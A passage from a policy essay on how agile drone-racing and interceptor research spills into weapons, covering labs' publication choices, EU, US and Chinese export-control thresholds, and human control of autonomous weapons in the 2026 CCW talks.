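A follow-up, *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sends three pursuers after one evader and trains them against a wider range of opponents, but it also doesn't address how to locate the target. *AgilePE* (2026), which trains both sides through self-play, cites earlier work in which drones with onboard tracking physically captured manoeuvring targets. The separate parts of an agile autonomous interceptor therefore exist, but these studies don't combine them at speeds close to a Shahed's.

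### Shared software

Racing research can be justified on defensive grounds only if it helps interceptors. *AgilePE* cites a racing study as one reason for its choice of control method. Gavin and colleagues cite Swift as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce agile flight, and their simulator uses a quadrotor model from a paper by Scaramuzza and two co-authors. Gavin works for Thales, a French arms and electronics manufacturer. These links are better evidence that the Zurich laboratory's research has reached the arms industry than anything known about Lanius, although the result so far is a laboratory demonstration with a net, not a weapon.

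There is no comparable evidence that racing papers have improved the interceptors now in service, such as Merops and the Sting. That claim is as open to doubt as the claim that they have improved today's strike drones.

The same companies often make both strike drones and interceptors. SkyFall builds the Shrike strike drone and the P1-SUN interceptor, and Perennial Autonomy supplied Merops, Hornet and Bumblebee to the US Army under a single agreement. Defense News calls the Bumblebee V2 an interceptor, while Ukrainian soldiers have described Bumblebees that attack targets with or without a pilot. Strike drones and interceptors from the same company probably share some code, because both have to find an object in a camera image, follow it and steer into it, but a shared manufacturer doesn't prove that they do.

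The recognition software needs different training pictures for intercepting drones and for striking ground targets, and a drone against the sky is probably easier to recognize than a camouflaged vehicle. The steering software needs less change. If it can hit a dodging aircraft, it should easily hit a truck, so a laboratory that publishes it for defenders also makes it available to attackers. It would help a strike drone less than an interceptor, however, because most of a strike drone's targets are slow.

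### How attackers adapt

Attackers also respond to better defences. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) traces this through 2026. Ukraine flew nearly 55 percent more interceptor missions in March than in February, and after heavy attacks in May, Russian launches declined. Russia then switched to jet drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine shot down fell. By the end of August, Ukraine had four potential interceptors for jet drones (NV's *Khmara*, 2026), and a month later it reported its record interception rate of 84 percent.

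Each side's advantage lasted a few months, but the defence was still worth having. Vivdych's figures imply that Russia launched about 1,100 jets in that week in November. Raising the share shot down from 77 to 90 percent would have stopped over 140 more. But Russia got past the interceptors with a faster engine, and Ukraine needed faster interceptors in reply, because better flight software can't make up for a top speed that is too low.

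If attackers turn to dodging, the research will help them too. Gavin's team had to train a good evader to train a good pursuer. The catch rate for a pursuer using proportional navigation fell from 68.8 to 49.2 percent when the trained evader replaced the simple escape rule. The attacker also has an advantage in numbers, since one drone that gets through can be enough. Ruitenberg (2026), in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses*, quotes an officer who thinks drones are "a couple of steps ahead" of countermeasures.

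Interceptors can also protect the side that started the war. Russia could use the same methods to defend its refineries against Ukrainian drones, or to shield an advancing army.

### Attacks on uncrewed targets

An interceptor that automatically attacks a drone avoids the most serious objection to autonomous weapons, that a machine decides to kill a person. Nobody is on board a Shahed, and destroying it may save the people it was sent to kill. The practical case for automation is also stronger when a crew has six seconds to react. Some treaty proposals distinguish between types of target for reasons like these.

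Other objections to automatic attack are weaker when the target is a drone rather than a person, but they still apply. The software might mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone. A light aeroplane can fly about as fast as a propeller-driven Shahed, and civil aircraft cross Poland and Romania every day. Wreckage and interceptors that miss could also cause harm when they fall, and Gavin and colleagues chose a net partly to avoid uncontrolled crashes. An army can reduce these risks by letting interceptors attack automatically only at certain heights, in closed airspace or during a raid.

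These limits depend on how an army uses the interceptor, and someone who copies the software need not keep them. An interceptor whose software recognises only drones is much easier to defend morally, but someone else could retrain the same software on pictures of vehicles or people. The case for automatic attacks on drones is therefore a good reason to build interceptors, but a weaker reason to publish everything that makes them work.

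## What laboratories can withhold and what export law covers

A laboratory that has built a fast autonomous drone can decide what to publish, whom to work with and whose money to accept. Export law may also require a licence before the drone, its software or the knowledge behind it goes abroad. Neither these choices nor export law does much to keep agile-flight research from being used in weapons, because laboratories can keep code secret but not the ideas in their papers, and export law hardly covers small drones that fly for a few minutes.

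### Code, licences and partners

Scaramuzza, who runs the Zurich racing laboratory, told Swissinfo that researchers can withhold parts of their code or share it only under licence. He said some already do so for ethical or commercial reasons.

The effect of withholding code depends on which part a laboratory withholds. Swift's trained policy flies one kind of drone round one course, so almost nobody else could use it. The simulator and the training program are more useful, because another team could use them to train policies for its own drone. But a good engineer can often rewrite both from the paper. When Green and colleagues, from the same laboratory, published their method for flying unfamiliar courses, they included the formula for each part of the reward, a table of the weights and step-by-step instructions for generating courses. If such a paper gives a weapons maker a one-year head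 start, and rewriting the code takes three months, withholding the code removes only a quarter of that head start.

A large arms company could easily tolerate that delay. A small armed group without experienced engineers might never get the software to work, and a small rescue organisation might not either.

A laboratory could license its code for research and rescue work, for example, and forbid military use. Such a licence would not count as open source under the standard definition, which rules out restrictions on how people use the software. It would also be hard to enforce. A university can sue a company that breaks the terms, if it finds out, but it can do little about an army at war. Copyright also protects the text of a program but not the method, so a company can read the paper and write its own version.

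Universities can also screen their partners, as Zurich does with its approval procedure for joint projects. Screening can stop a laboratory from unintentionally joining a weapons project, but it can't stop a company from using published work without asking. The Swiss export authority checks only projects that involve dual-use goods, which may not include a small racing drone.

### Military money and public appeals

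Some laboratories refuse military money, either by choice or because their university has a civil clause, a commitment to do only civil research. Such clauses are best known from German universities. Refusing the money keeps a defence ministry from choosing the research questions, but the ministry can still read the papers. If Scaramuzza's account of his DARPA project is right, refusing that grant would have made little difference to the American military, unless the research depended on the money.

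In Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s lead in AI drone technology raises ethical questions*, Marcello Ienca, an ethics researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, proposed two milder measures. He said researchers who take military money should disclose it and explain how they handle conflicts of interest, and universities should train scientists to recognise the risks, as they have long done in chemistry and biology. When the article first appeared, in January 2023, Zurich had an awareness plan but no compulsory training, and EPFL required ethics courses only for new students. Training would not prevent misuse, but it might lead researchers to think about a risky detail before publication, while they can still leave it out.

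Signing a public appeal requires even less. In November 2021, eight Swiss researchers, including Scaramuzza, wrote to the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, urging the government to make sure that algorithms never decide whether a person lives or dies. Cassis replied that the government shared "many of the legal, ethical and security concerns". The letter became public only in January 2023, when the newspaper SonntagsBlick reported on it.

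The researchers were asking for limits on weapons, and Swissinfo mentions no promise to limit their own research. In 2017, Elon Musk and 115 other robotics and AI experts also appealed to the United Nations for government action, but did not explicitly ask for a ban, according to ITPro's *Elon Musk and 115 robotics experts write to the UN*. A pledge to abstain would be stronger, because colleagues and journalists could hold signatories to it. It would only be useful here if it specified what signatories will not do, since hardly any racing researchers think they are working on weapons.

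Swiss public bodies that might have set rules mostly left the matter to others. The Swiss National Science Foundation told the reporters that researchers and their institutions were primarily responsible. Innosuisse, the state agency that supports start-ups, said companies had to comply with the law themselves, and the state secretariat for research pointed to the universities. The decision therefore often falls to individual professors, whose careers depend on publishing.

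### Objections to restraint

Scaramuzza favours some restraint but considers censorship of any kind dangerous, because research depends on sharing knowledge. An author who chooses to withhold part of a program is not censoring research, but the distinction is harder to draw when a university or funder expects the author to withhold it. Secrecy also makes results harder to check, because other researchers need the code, not just a video of the drone, to find out whether the method works as well as the paper claims.

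A more practical objection is that somebody else will publish anyway. Suppose five laboratories are working on the same problem, and each has an even chance of publishing a solution within a year. The chance that at least one publishes is 97 percent. It falls to 94 percent if one laboratory keeps its results secret, and to 50 percent if four do. Restraint therefore works only if nearly every laboratory joins in. The code for SUPER, the fast lidar drone from Hong Kong, is already public.

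This objection is mostly right for general methods of flying fast, which several laboratories are developing at once. It is weaker when one laboratory is far ahead, since that laboratory can delay a result by itself. It also doesn't apply to a researcher who wants no part in killing, whether or not his refusal changes anything.

Civil users also lose out when laboratories withhold their work. According to the University of Zurich's *In the media*, Scaramuzza's group aims to develop search-and-rescue drones that could find their own way through a building after an earthquake. A laboratory can reduce the loss by licensing its code to rescue services, but it can't do this for users it has never heard of, many of whom have benefited from open publication.

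Some people think researchers should help to defend their country. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the European commissioner for research, wants Europe to take risks on "technologies that keep us safe", including drones. That goal may justify working with an army, but not publishing methods that its enemy can also use.

The case for withholding is therefore strongest for the few results that are close to being usable in a weapon and that nobody else is about to publish. Software that follows a moving person through a building at speed might meet both conditions, but a better way of training a drone to fly through gates probably doesn't.

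### Europe's civil-only rule

European grants pay for much of this research. Green and colleagues, for example, received money from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and from the European Research Council. Horizon Europe has its own civil clause, which limits funding to projects with civilian applications, according to SwissCore's *From dual use innovation to research security*.

The clause restricts the purpose of a project but not what others do with the results. A control policy that can fly unfamiliar courses might help inspect a factory, so the EU could fund it as civil research. The researchers could publish the method for everyone, including armies.

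The EU has begun to relax even this rule. Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme* reports that in September 2025 the EU's research ministers said they wanted to allow dual-use projects under certain conditions. A week later the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on an exception to the civil clause. In June 2026 the Commission opened the European Innovation Council, the part of the programme that supports new companies, to dual-use and defence technology.

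Small companies can now apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million for dual-use products, including robots and AI. The Commission also set aside €100 million to invest in defence companies, including makers of drones and counter-drone systems in the EU and Ukraine. The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development* (2026) reports that no EU programme had bought shares in defence companies before. This money is for companies, so it does not directly change the rules for a university racing laboratory, but a start-up founded by the laboratory's former students could apply.

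The next Horizon Europe programme, from 2028 to 2034, may go further. The position that member states agreed in June 2026 makes "dual-use by design" a principle for the whole programme. Dual-use projects would have special calls, but other parts of the programme could fund them too. The European Innovation Council could also support projects with only a defence purpose, up to a spending limit. The European University Association strongly opposes the defence-only projects and wants dual-use research confined to clearly identified calls (EUA, 2026).

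These rules are not final. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reports that a committee of the European Parliament adopted its position on 10 November 2026. Negotiations can start only after the full Parliament approves that position and the member states agree on their mandate, including the overall funding.

Dropping the civil clause would probably have little immediate effect on what racing laboratories publish, because they already publish methods that armies could use. It would have more effect on who takes part, since arms companies could join projects openly. Those companies might insist on keeping some results secret, which would make less of the research public.

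### How the control lists work

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states, including the United States, Russia and most EU members, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods subject to export controls. Its purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of them, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Each government writes the lists into its own law and decides whether to license individual exports.

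The EU combines the Wassenaar dual-use list with those of several other groups in one annex, which it updates about once a year. The version in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) runs to about 250 pages. Anything listed in the annex needs a licence to leave the EU. Goods designed or modified for military use are on a separate list.

The annex covers knowledge and software as well as objects, but only if they are closely enough connected to a listed item. Technical knowledge needs a licence if it is "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item, and "required" here covers only the knowledge that gives the item the property for which it is listed. If a drone is listed because it can fly for two hours, this includes knowledge of how to make it fly that long, but not of how to make it turn sharply.

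Knowledge and software are exempt if they are already in the public domain, meaning available without restrictions on passing them on. Basic scientific research is also exempt, but the annex defines it as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Teaching a drone to win races seems to be a practical aim, and Green and colleagues describe their results as a step towards using such drones in the real world. Racing researchers are therefore better off relying on the exemption for published work than on the one for basic research.

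### Thirty minutes or three hours

The EU's export control list covers drones that can fly under control beyond the operator's natural sight, but only if they can stay in the air long enough. China and the United States use the same approach with different limits, and both countries changed their limits in 2026.

| | Shorter flights | Longer flights |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 30 minutes to under 1 hour: licence if the drone can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h | 1 hour or more: licence |
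| United States, since August 2026 | Under 3 hours: anti-terrorism controls only | 3 hours or more: national security controls |
| China, since 18 November 2026 | 30 minutes to under 3 hours, with the same gust test: simplified certificate | 3 hours or more: licence |

The EU published a new version of its list in November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) summarizes the changes and mentions none for drones, so the limits in the table probably still apply.

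The American limits used to match Europe's. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs the American controls, let exporters send commercial drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members without a licence, because such drones were widely available abroad. In August it raised the national security limit to three hours and dropped the gust test. It also lifted national security controls on software and technology for drones below the new limit, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones*. Restrictions on military users and uses still apply.

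China's new rules also cover autopilots specially designed for drones and certain radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, quotes an expert who thinks the simpler procedure for shorter flights will spare normal trade. The rules on autopilots could affect small drones much more than any limit on flight time, because most of the parts for racing and strike drones have come from China and all of these drones need a flight controller. How many flight controllers the rules cover will depend on their technical details and on how officials apply them.

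None of the three endurance limits depends on speed, acceleration or the ability to fly without a pilot. Only the gust test measures how well a drone flies, and a racing drone with thrust of several times its weight would probably pass it easily. But a drone can be dangerous without flying for long. At 100 km/h it covers 15 kilometres in nine minutes, the distance reached by all the models in the long-range category of the Pentagon's second Gauntlet. An unarmed drone with the same range could stay well below every limit.

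Until December 2015, according to LexBlog, the EU list included drones that could navigate and control their flight autonomously. The first autonomous drone race took place the following year, when racing drones that would have needed a licence under the old rule no longer did. The old rule would be hard to bring back, because ordinary camera drones now have autopilots too.

### The racing drone

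A 966-gram drone like MonoRace's flies for only a few minutes, so the EU export control list does not cover it as a drone. A European laboratory sending one to a partner outside the EU would still have to check its parts, because other sections of the list cover certain sensors and navigation equipment. However, racing teams mostly use ordinary commercial components.

In the United States, the August rule may have added racing drones to the export control list. Global Sanctions' *BIS eases US export controls on drones* (2026) reports that drones with less than three hours' endurance are now in a category subject only to anti-terrorism controls, and mentions no minimum endurance. If there is none, the category includes racing drones, though exporters would not need a licence for most countries.

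A drone that is not on the EU list can still need an export licence because of what the buyer plans to do with it. This rule, known as a catch-all control, covers items that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, for example, or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. It normally applies only if the authorities have warned the exporter or the exporter knows about the plan. In the Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia, grounds for suspicion are enough, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

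The EU also restricts trade with particular organisations. On 25 November 2026, it added measures against 15 Russian entities that support the country's arms industry (Council of the EU, *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*, 2026).

These rules would make it illegal to knowingly send the racing drone to a Russian weapons factory. They are less effective when the buyer hides behind a trading company in another country. Russia got the small Nvidia computers in its drones despite years of sanctions. The catch-all rule on military use also doesn't cover countries that aren't under an embargo, so a weapons manufacturer in one of them could buy the drone, take it apart and learn from it.

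### The code and the paper

The annex also covers software specially designed or modified for listed items. The racing drone's software has no connection to a listed drone, so it normally needs no licence either. If the laboratory adapted it for an aircraft that can fly for two hours and emailed the adapted program to a partner outside the EU, the laboratory might need a licence.

Software that a laboratory puts on a public website without restrictions is in the public domain and exempt from export control. The law is therefore stricter with a laboratory that shares code with one carefully chosen partner than with one that publishes it for everyone. Scaramuzza's suggestion to share code only under licence could bring a program back under control, because a licence that limits who may receive it may take it out of the public domain.

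This exemption exists because, although a government can refuse to let one company send a file to another, a licence requirement would mostly burden honest users once anyone can download the file. The catch-all rule hardly helps with downloads, because the laboratory usually doesn't know who the users are.

The paper is the simplest case, because once it is published the knowledge in it is exempt from export controls, even if an arms company finds it more useful than the drone. A draft sent abroad before publication isn't exempt, and could in principle need a licence if it contained knowledge required for a listed item. Racing papers rarely contain such knowledge, because knowing how to train a fast policy doesn't help keep a drone in the air for an hour.

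### The doctoral student

A student from outside the EU who learns to train racing policies in Delft or Zurich takes home practical experience that isn't in published papers. Export law can treat teaching and training as transfers of technology, but only if the subject is controlled, and racing drones are not. A supervisor might still need permission if he knew the student would use the training for a weapon in a country under embargo, but he would seldom know that.

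American law is stricter in one respect, because it treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A conversation in a laboratory can therefore need a licence. But the August rule lifted national security controls on technology for drones with less than three hours' endurance, so this requirement rarely affects racing research.

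Export law mostly doesn't cover experience that someone gains legally in civil work and uses for a weapon years later. This would be hard to control without treating foreign students, who do much of the work in robotics laboratories, as suspects. A rule for foreigners would also not cover citizens who join an arms company at home. Anduril openly looks for such people at the AI Grand Prix.

### When the drone becomes a weapon

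The law treats a loitering munition differently because its purpose matters more than its flight time. Elbit's Lanius can fly for only seven minutes, less than a quarter of the EU's shortest limit for civil drones, but it belongs on a military list because Elbit built it to carry explosives and attack people. Canada's list, which Global Affairs Canada publishes, includes drones "specially designed or modified for military use". The United States also has separate entries for military drones, and the August rule clarified them, according to Learn Export Compliance.

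The word "modified" matters for racing drones because a drone can leave a European factory as a sports product without a licence and become a weapon when someone attaches an explosive to it. The military list covers the finished weapon, so exporting it would then require a licence for military goods. But if soldiers attach the explosive near the front, as Ukrainians did with the first strike drones, the weapon may never cross a border again, and the civil list does not cover the parts used to make it.

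Racing software can also become military software when a company adapts it to guide a weapon, even if most of the code stays the same. Officials can control the export of the adapted version, but not of the public code it started from.

Ienca told Swissinfo that export controls "hardly work for AI" because they are written for particular applications, while AI software can serve many purposes. He is largely right about racing software. But the military lists still matter, because a company needs a licence to sell a complete guided weapon abroad, however much of its technology came from open research.

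The EU could try to close the gap for civil drones. It is evaluating its dual-use rules and has asked the public for evidence through the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*. Export controls based on speed or acceleration would cover racing drones for the first time, but they would also cover the drones that teenagers race at weekends, and similar parts would still be on sale elsewhere. Controlling software that recognises and pursues people or vehicles would address the danger more directly. Even that would not affect published code unless governments gave up the public-domain exemption, which would bring back the censorship that Scaramuzza warned about.

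## Human control at high speed and the talks on autonomous weapons

Export law governs where a company may sell a weapon, while the laws of war govern how soldiers may use it. Since 2014, governments have been discussing in Geneva whether the laws of war need new rules for weapons that select their own targets. Much of the disagreement is about human control, meaning the degree to which a person decides on, understands and can stop an attack.

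A person in full control knows what the target is and what is around it, decides to attack it, and can still call off the attack if something changes. A weapon can leave its user with only some of these abilities. A soldier who lays a mine decides that it should explode, but doesn't know who will step on it and usually can't stop it from exploding.

### Fourteen seconds

Suppose a pilot marks a parked military lorry from 400 metres away, and terminal guidance flies the drone towards it at 28 metres per second, about MonoRace's top speed. The drone arrives in a little over 14 seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 20 metres in that time, so a person who was behind a wall when the pilot marked the lorry could be standing next to it when the drone hits.

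The pilot can call off the attack while the radio link works, but not instantly. If he needs two seconds to notice a change and decide, and the link adds a tenth of a second, he can't respond to anything that happens in the last 2.1 seconds, when the drone is within 59 metres of the lorry. CSIS reported link delays of two to three seconds in Ukraine. With a link delay of 2.5 seconds, that distance grows to 126 metres.

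A jammer with a range of 250 metres takes away most of the remaining time, because it cuts the link almost nine seconds before impact and any command to stop has to reach the drone before then. With the good link, the pilot can respond only to what happens in the first 3.3 seconds after he marks the lorry, and the slow link reduces this to 0.9 seconds. These times are so short that in practice he has made his decision once he marks the target.

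A slower drone leaves its operator more control while the link works, but it also flies for longer after the link fails.

| Speed | Marking to impact | Pilot can respond to events in the first | Time without a link | Distance a person walks in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m/s | 28.6 s | 8.6 s | 17.9 s | 25 m |
| 28 m/s | 14.3 s | 3.3 s | 8.9 s | 13 m |
| 56 m/s | 7.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.5 s | 6 m |

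A faster drone gives its pilot less time to intervene, but it also shortens the period after the pilot can no longer intervene, when something could still go wrong. A speed limit for strike drones would therefore give pilots more time to intervene but lengthen that later period.

### After the pilot has marked the target

The pilot chose the target, but if a civilian walks up to the lorry after the link has failed, the pilot won't know and can't stop the drone. How much control he had depends on how well he could foresee the next 14 seconds. He could be fairly sure that nobody would approach the lorry on an empty track behind the front, but not on a market street.

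The software might also lose the lorry in smoke and shift to a similar one nearby, which nobody decided to attack and which could belong to an aid organisation. If the tracker made a mistake, the drone malfunctioned, as guided missiles sometimes do. But if its developers designed it to look for another vehicle of the same type, the software selected the target, and the drone was an autonomous weapon for the last part of its flight. An outside observer could hardly tell whether the switch was a mistake or part of the design.

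A drone that enters a building to search for armed people leaves its user with less control from the start, because he has seen the building but not the target. Article 36 (2024), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, notes that the user of an autonomous weapon neither chooses nor knows the specific target or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. He has approved a "target profile", a general description that the software compares with what the weapon's sensors detect. He can still choose the building, the time and the profile, but he may not know who else is inside, and the walls may block his radio signal.

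### Is approval before launch enough?

Armies have long used weapons that they can't recall. An artillery shell can take a minute to reach a distant target, and the gunner can't stop it if a civilian arrives in the meantime. If that is acceptable, letting a drone fly for 14 seconds without a link seems acceptable too. The drone will probably also land closer to the lorry than a shell would.

Turkey has made a similar legal argument. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the expert group's final report should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. A rule requiring a working link until impact would forbid terminal guidance when the link is lost, which is the situation armies bought it for. Soldiers who could no longer use it might fire artillery instead, which could put more civilians at risk. The rule would also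 be hard to apply to interceptors, whose crews may have only seconds to react.

The comparison with artillery gets weaker as the software gets more freedom. A shell that misses usually lands near the point the gunner chose, and he can look up how far it is likely to stray. A drone that picks the wrong vehicle can fly to a place nobody considered. The user's knowledge also goes out of date quickly. A person on foot can arrive from anywhere within 20 metres in 14.3 seconds, an area of about 1,260 square metres, and from anywhere within 840 metres in ten minutes, an area more than 1,700 times as large. A user who approves an attack ten minutes beforehand is therefore much less able to check who might be there when it happens.

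*Increasing Complexity*, a 2023 report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why older automatic weapons caused less concern. Some defensive systems, for example, fire only at incoming shells and missiles, and their operators are close by. They understand what will trigger the weapon, notice when the surroundings change and can switch it off. The operator of a drone that flies away to look for vehicles or people has none of these advantages.

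Approval can also become a formality. An operator who sees a red square around a vehicle, with a high confidence score, may approve the attack without looking carefully. The advocacy group Article 36 wants rules to cover weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, because an army could otherwise satisfy the rules by having someone press a button every time.

A drone also differs from a shell in that it can turn away. Developers could program it to break off its attack if it loses the target, if the flight takes longer than expected or if a person appears nearby. None of this requires a radio link, although recognising a person in time is difficult. An army that leaves out such features can't justify the omission by saying that shells can't be recalled either.

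Prior approval therefore seems enough for the lorry if the pilot can see it clearly, impact is seconds away and civilians are unlikely to arrive. It doesn't seem enough for the building, because the user has approved an attack on anyone the software classifies as a fighter. Most real cases will fall between these two. The time and area involved, and how freely the software can change targets, matter more than the drone's speed.

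### Existing duties under the laws of war

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, already apply to every weapon in these examples. The rule of distinction allows soldiers to attack only fighters and military objects, not civilians or their property. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Soldiers must also take precautions, such as doing everything feasible to check the target and cancelling the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

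A broken link affects the duty to cancel an attack more than the other duties. A pilot without video can't see when a reason to cancel arises, so before he marks the lorry, he has to consider what might happen afterwards. A commander who knows that jammers will cut the link at 250 metres has to plan for nine seconds in which nobody can intervene. If the commander sends the drone into a crowded street anyway, he may break the law even if the pilot marked the right lorry.

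Using a drone inside a building is a harder case because soldiers may not attack an enemy who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A human soldier who enters a room can usually see raised hands. The drone's software would have to recognise them too, or the user would need good reason to believe that nobody inside would surrender.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty provision that gave the campaign group its name, also requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers can reject a drone that often confuses lorries with buses only if the army has tested it in realistic conditions. Nobody has published results from such tests for the guided drones now in use.

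Supporters of a treaty are least satisfied with existing law on responsibility. According to the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) in Geneva revises from session to session, nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. That rules out blaming the drone, but it may not identify anyone else. Suppose the developer tested the software properly, the commander relied on the tests and the pilot marked the right lorry, but the drone hit a bus. All three people may have acted lawfully. The state would still be answerable for the attack, but perhaps no individual would be.

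### The American directive

The best-known national policy on these weapons is US Directive 3000.09. Sari (2026), a legal paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, cites the version of 25 January 2023, which requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Requiring "control" would have been stricter, because a person can exercise judgment before launch and have no influence on the weapon afterwards. The directive's wording is therefore compatible with the view that prior approval is enough.

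Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of an autonomous weapon to the 2012 version of the policy. A weapon meant to attack only targets an operator has selected, such as the drone that flies to the marked lorry, is "semi-autonomous". The drone that searches the building is autonomous, and senior officials would normally have to review it before development and again before the army could use it. The directive doesn't ban either drone.

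It requires the weapon to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't, it has to break off or get instructions from the operator. A drone whose link is jammed can't get instructions, so it would have to be able to break off by itself.

These rules may soon change. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He also ordered an update of the directive, but the Pentagon had not released the update by late September (IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July for a modest update of the definitions. The Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo sets near-term deadlines for it (Vincent,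 *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

The directive binds only the American military, and the US government can change it on its own. This is one reason other governments want a treaty.

### The Red Cross proposal

In a working paper for the talks in Geneva, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly. It recommends limiting other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are "military objectives by nature".

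A tank is a military objective by nature. A house or a civilian car can become one through its use, for example if soldiers fire from the house or ride in the car. To tell whether this has happened, someone has to understand the situation, and software that recognises shapes can't do this reliably.

The proposal would forbid the drone that searches a building for armed people, but not the one that flies to the marked lorry, because a person selected that target. Software would be allowed to search a road for tanks by itself and attack them, subject to limits, even with people inside, because the ban depends on what the weapon looks for. Under this rule the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia would have been illegal if, as Ukrainian investigators believe, its software was looking for propane tanks at a petrol station. Attacking a civilian petrol station is generally illegal already, but the proposal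 would let investigators establish a violation from the software's list of targets, without finding out what the operators knew.

Armies have an obvious reason to resist a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Russian infantry now attacks in groups of two to four, and weapons limited by such a ban would be of little use against them. The ICRC would answer that mistakes are most likely and most harmful when the targets are people, since a soldier, a medic and a farmer can look much the same from above.

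In August 2026 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). They meant machines that target humans by themselves. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had gone further that month, writing in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia and from the V2U drones supports the coalition's claim but does not prove it.

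### Three years of drafting

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its member states began holding annual meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and moved them to a formal group of government experts in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) recounts that the member states agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force. From 2024 to 2026 the group spent 30 days in formal meetings on elements of a possible agreement, and it adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

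The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and without a human operator intervening. A drone attacking the marked lorry falls outside this description because a person identified and selected the target, but the drone that searches a building falls within it. An earlier draft made clear that a weapon can still meet the definition when a person has set the parameters of its targets.

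The description still leaves difficult cases open. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, points to the word "capable", which seems to cover a drone that could select targets even if its operator always does so. It may also cover a sensor that could supply data to such a weapon, whether or not it does. The Chair of the group said the new wording meant the same as the old, which had covered only "functionally integrated" components, but Sari doubts this.

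The final day of negotiations weakened the report. IANS, citing The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent almost 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors. They removed requirements that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack and that the weapons be predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that the final text no longer mentions ethical considerations or the ability to explain and trace what a system did.

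Some human control survived. The report still states that control and human judgment are needed to comply with international law. Days before the final changes, a statement in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed what the draft meant by this:

- a responsible chain of command
- limits on the types of target, time, area, scale and number of attacks
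- assurance that only a human can change the targets or the mission
- a way to deactivate the weapon

These measures match the parts of control fairly well. Limits on time and area keep the user's knowledge from getting too far out of date, the rule on changing targets preserves the user's decision, and deactivation lets the user stop the weapon. A jammed drone can't receive a command to deactivate, so it needs something like a timer. The December 2025 draft allowed for this by accepting weapons that destroy or deactivate themselves.

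### The decision of 21 November 2026

States then had to decide whether to turn these elements into a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama together proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

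On 21 November the CCW's review conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will decide whether the instrument is legally binding only after it is drafted. The two years match Schialer's timeline, but the treaty's supporters did not get the commitment to a protocol that they wanted.

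According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary, nonbinding rules to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia argues that existing law is sufficient. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called human control an important element but said states should decide for themselves what form it takes. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. They might, for example by hitting the right vehicle more often than artillery does, but Russia's use of such drones in Zaporizhzhia does little to support this claim.

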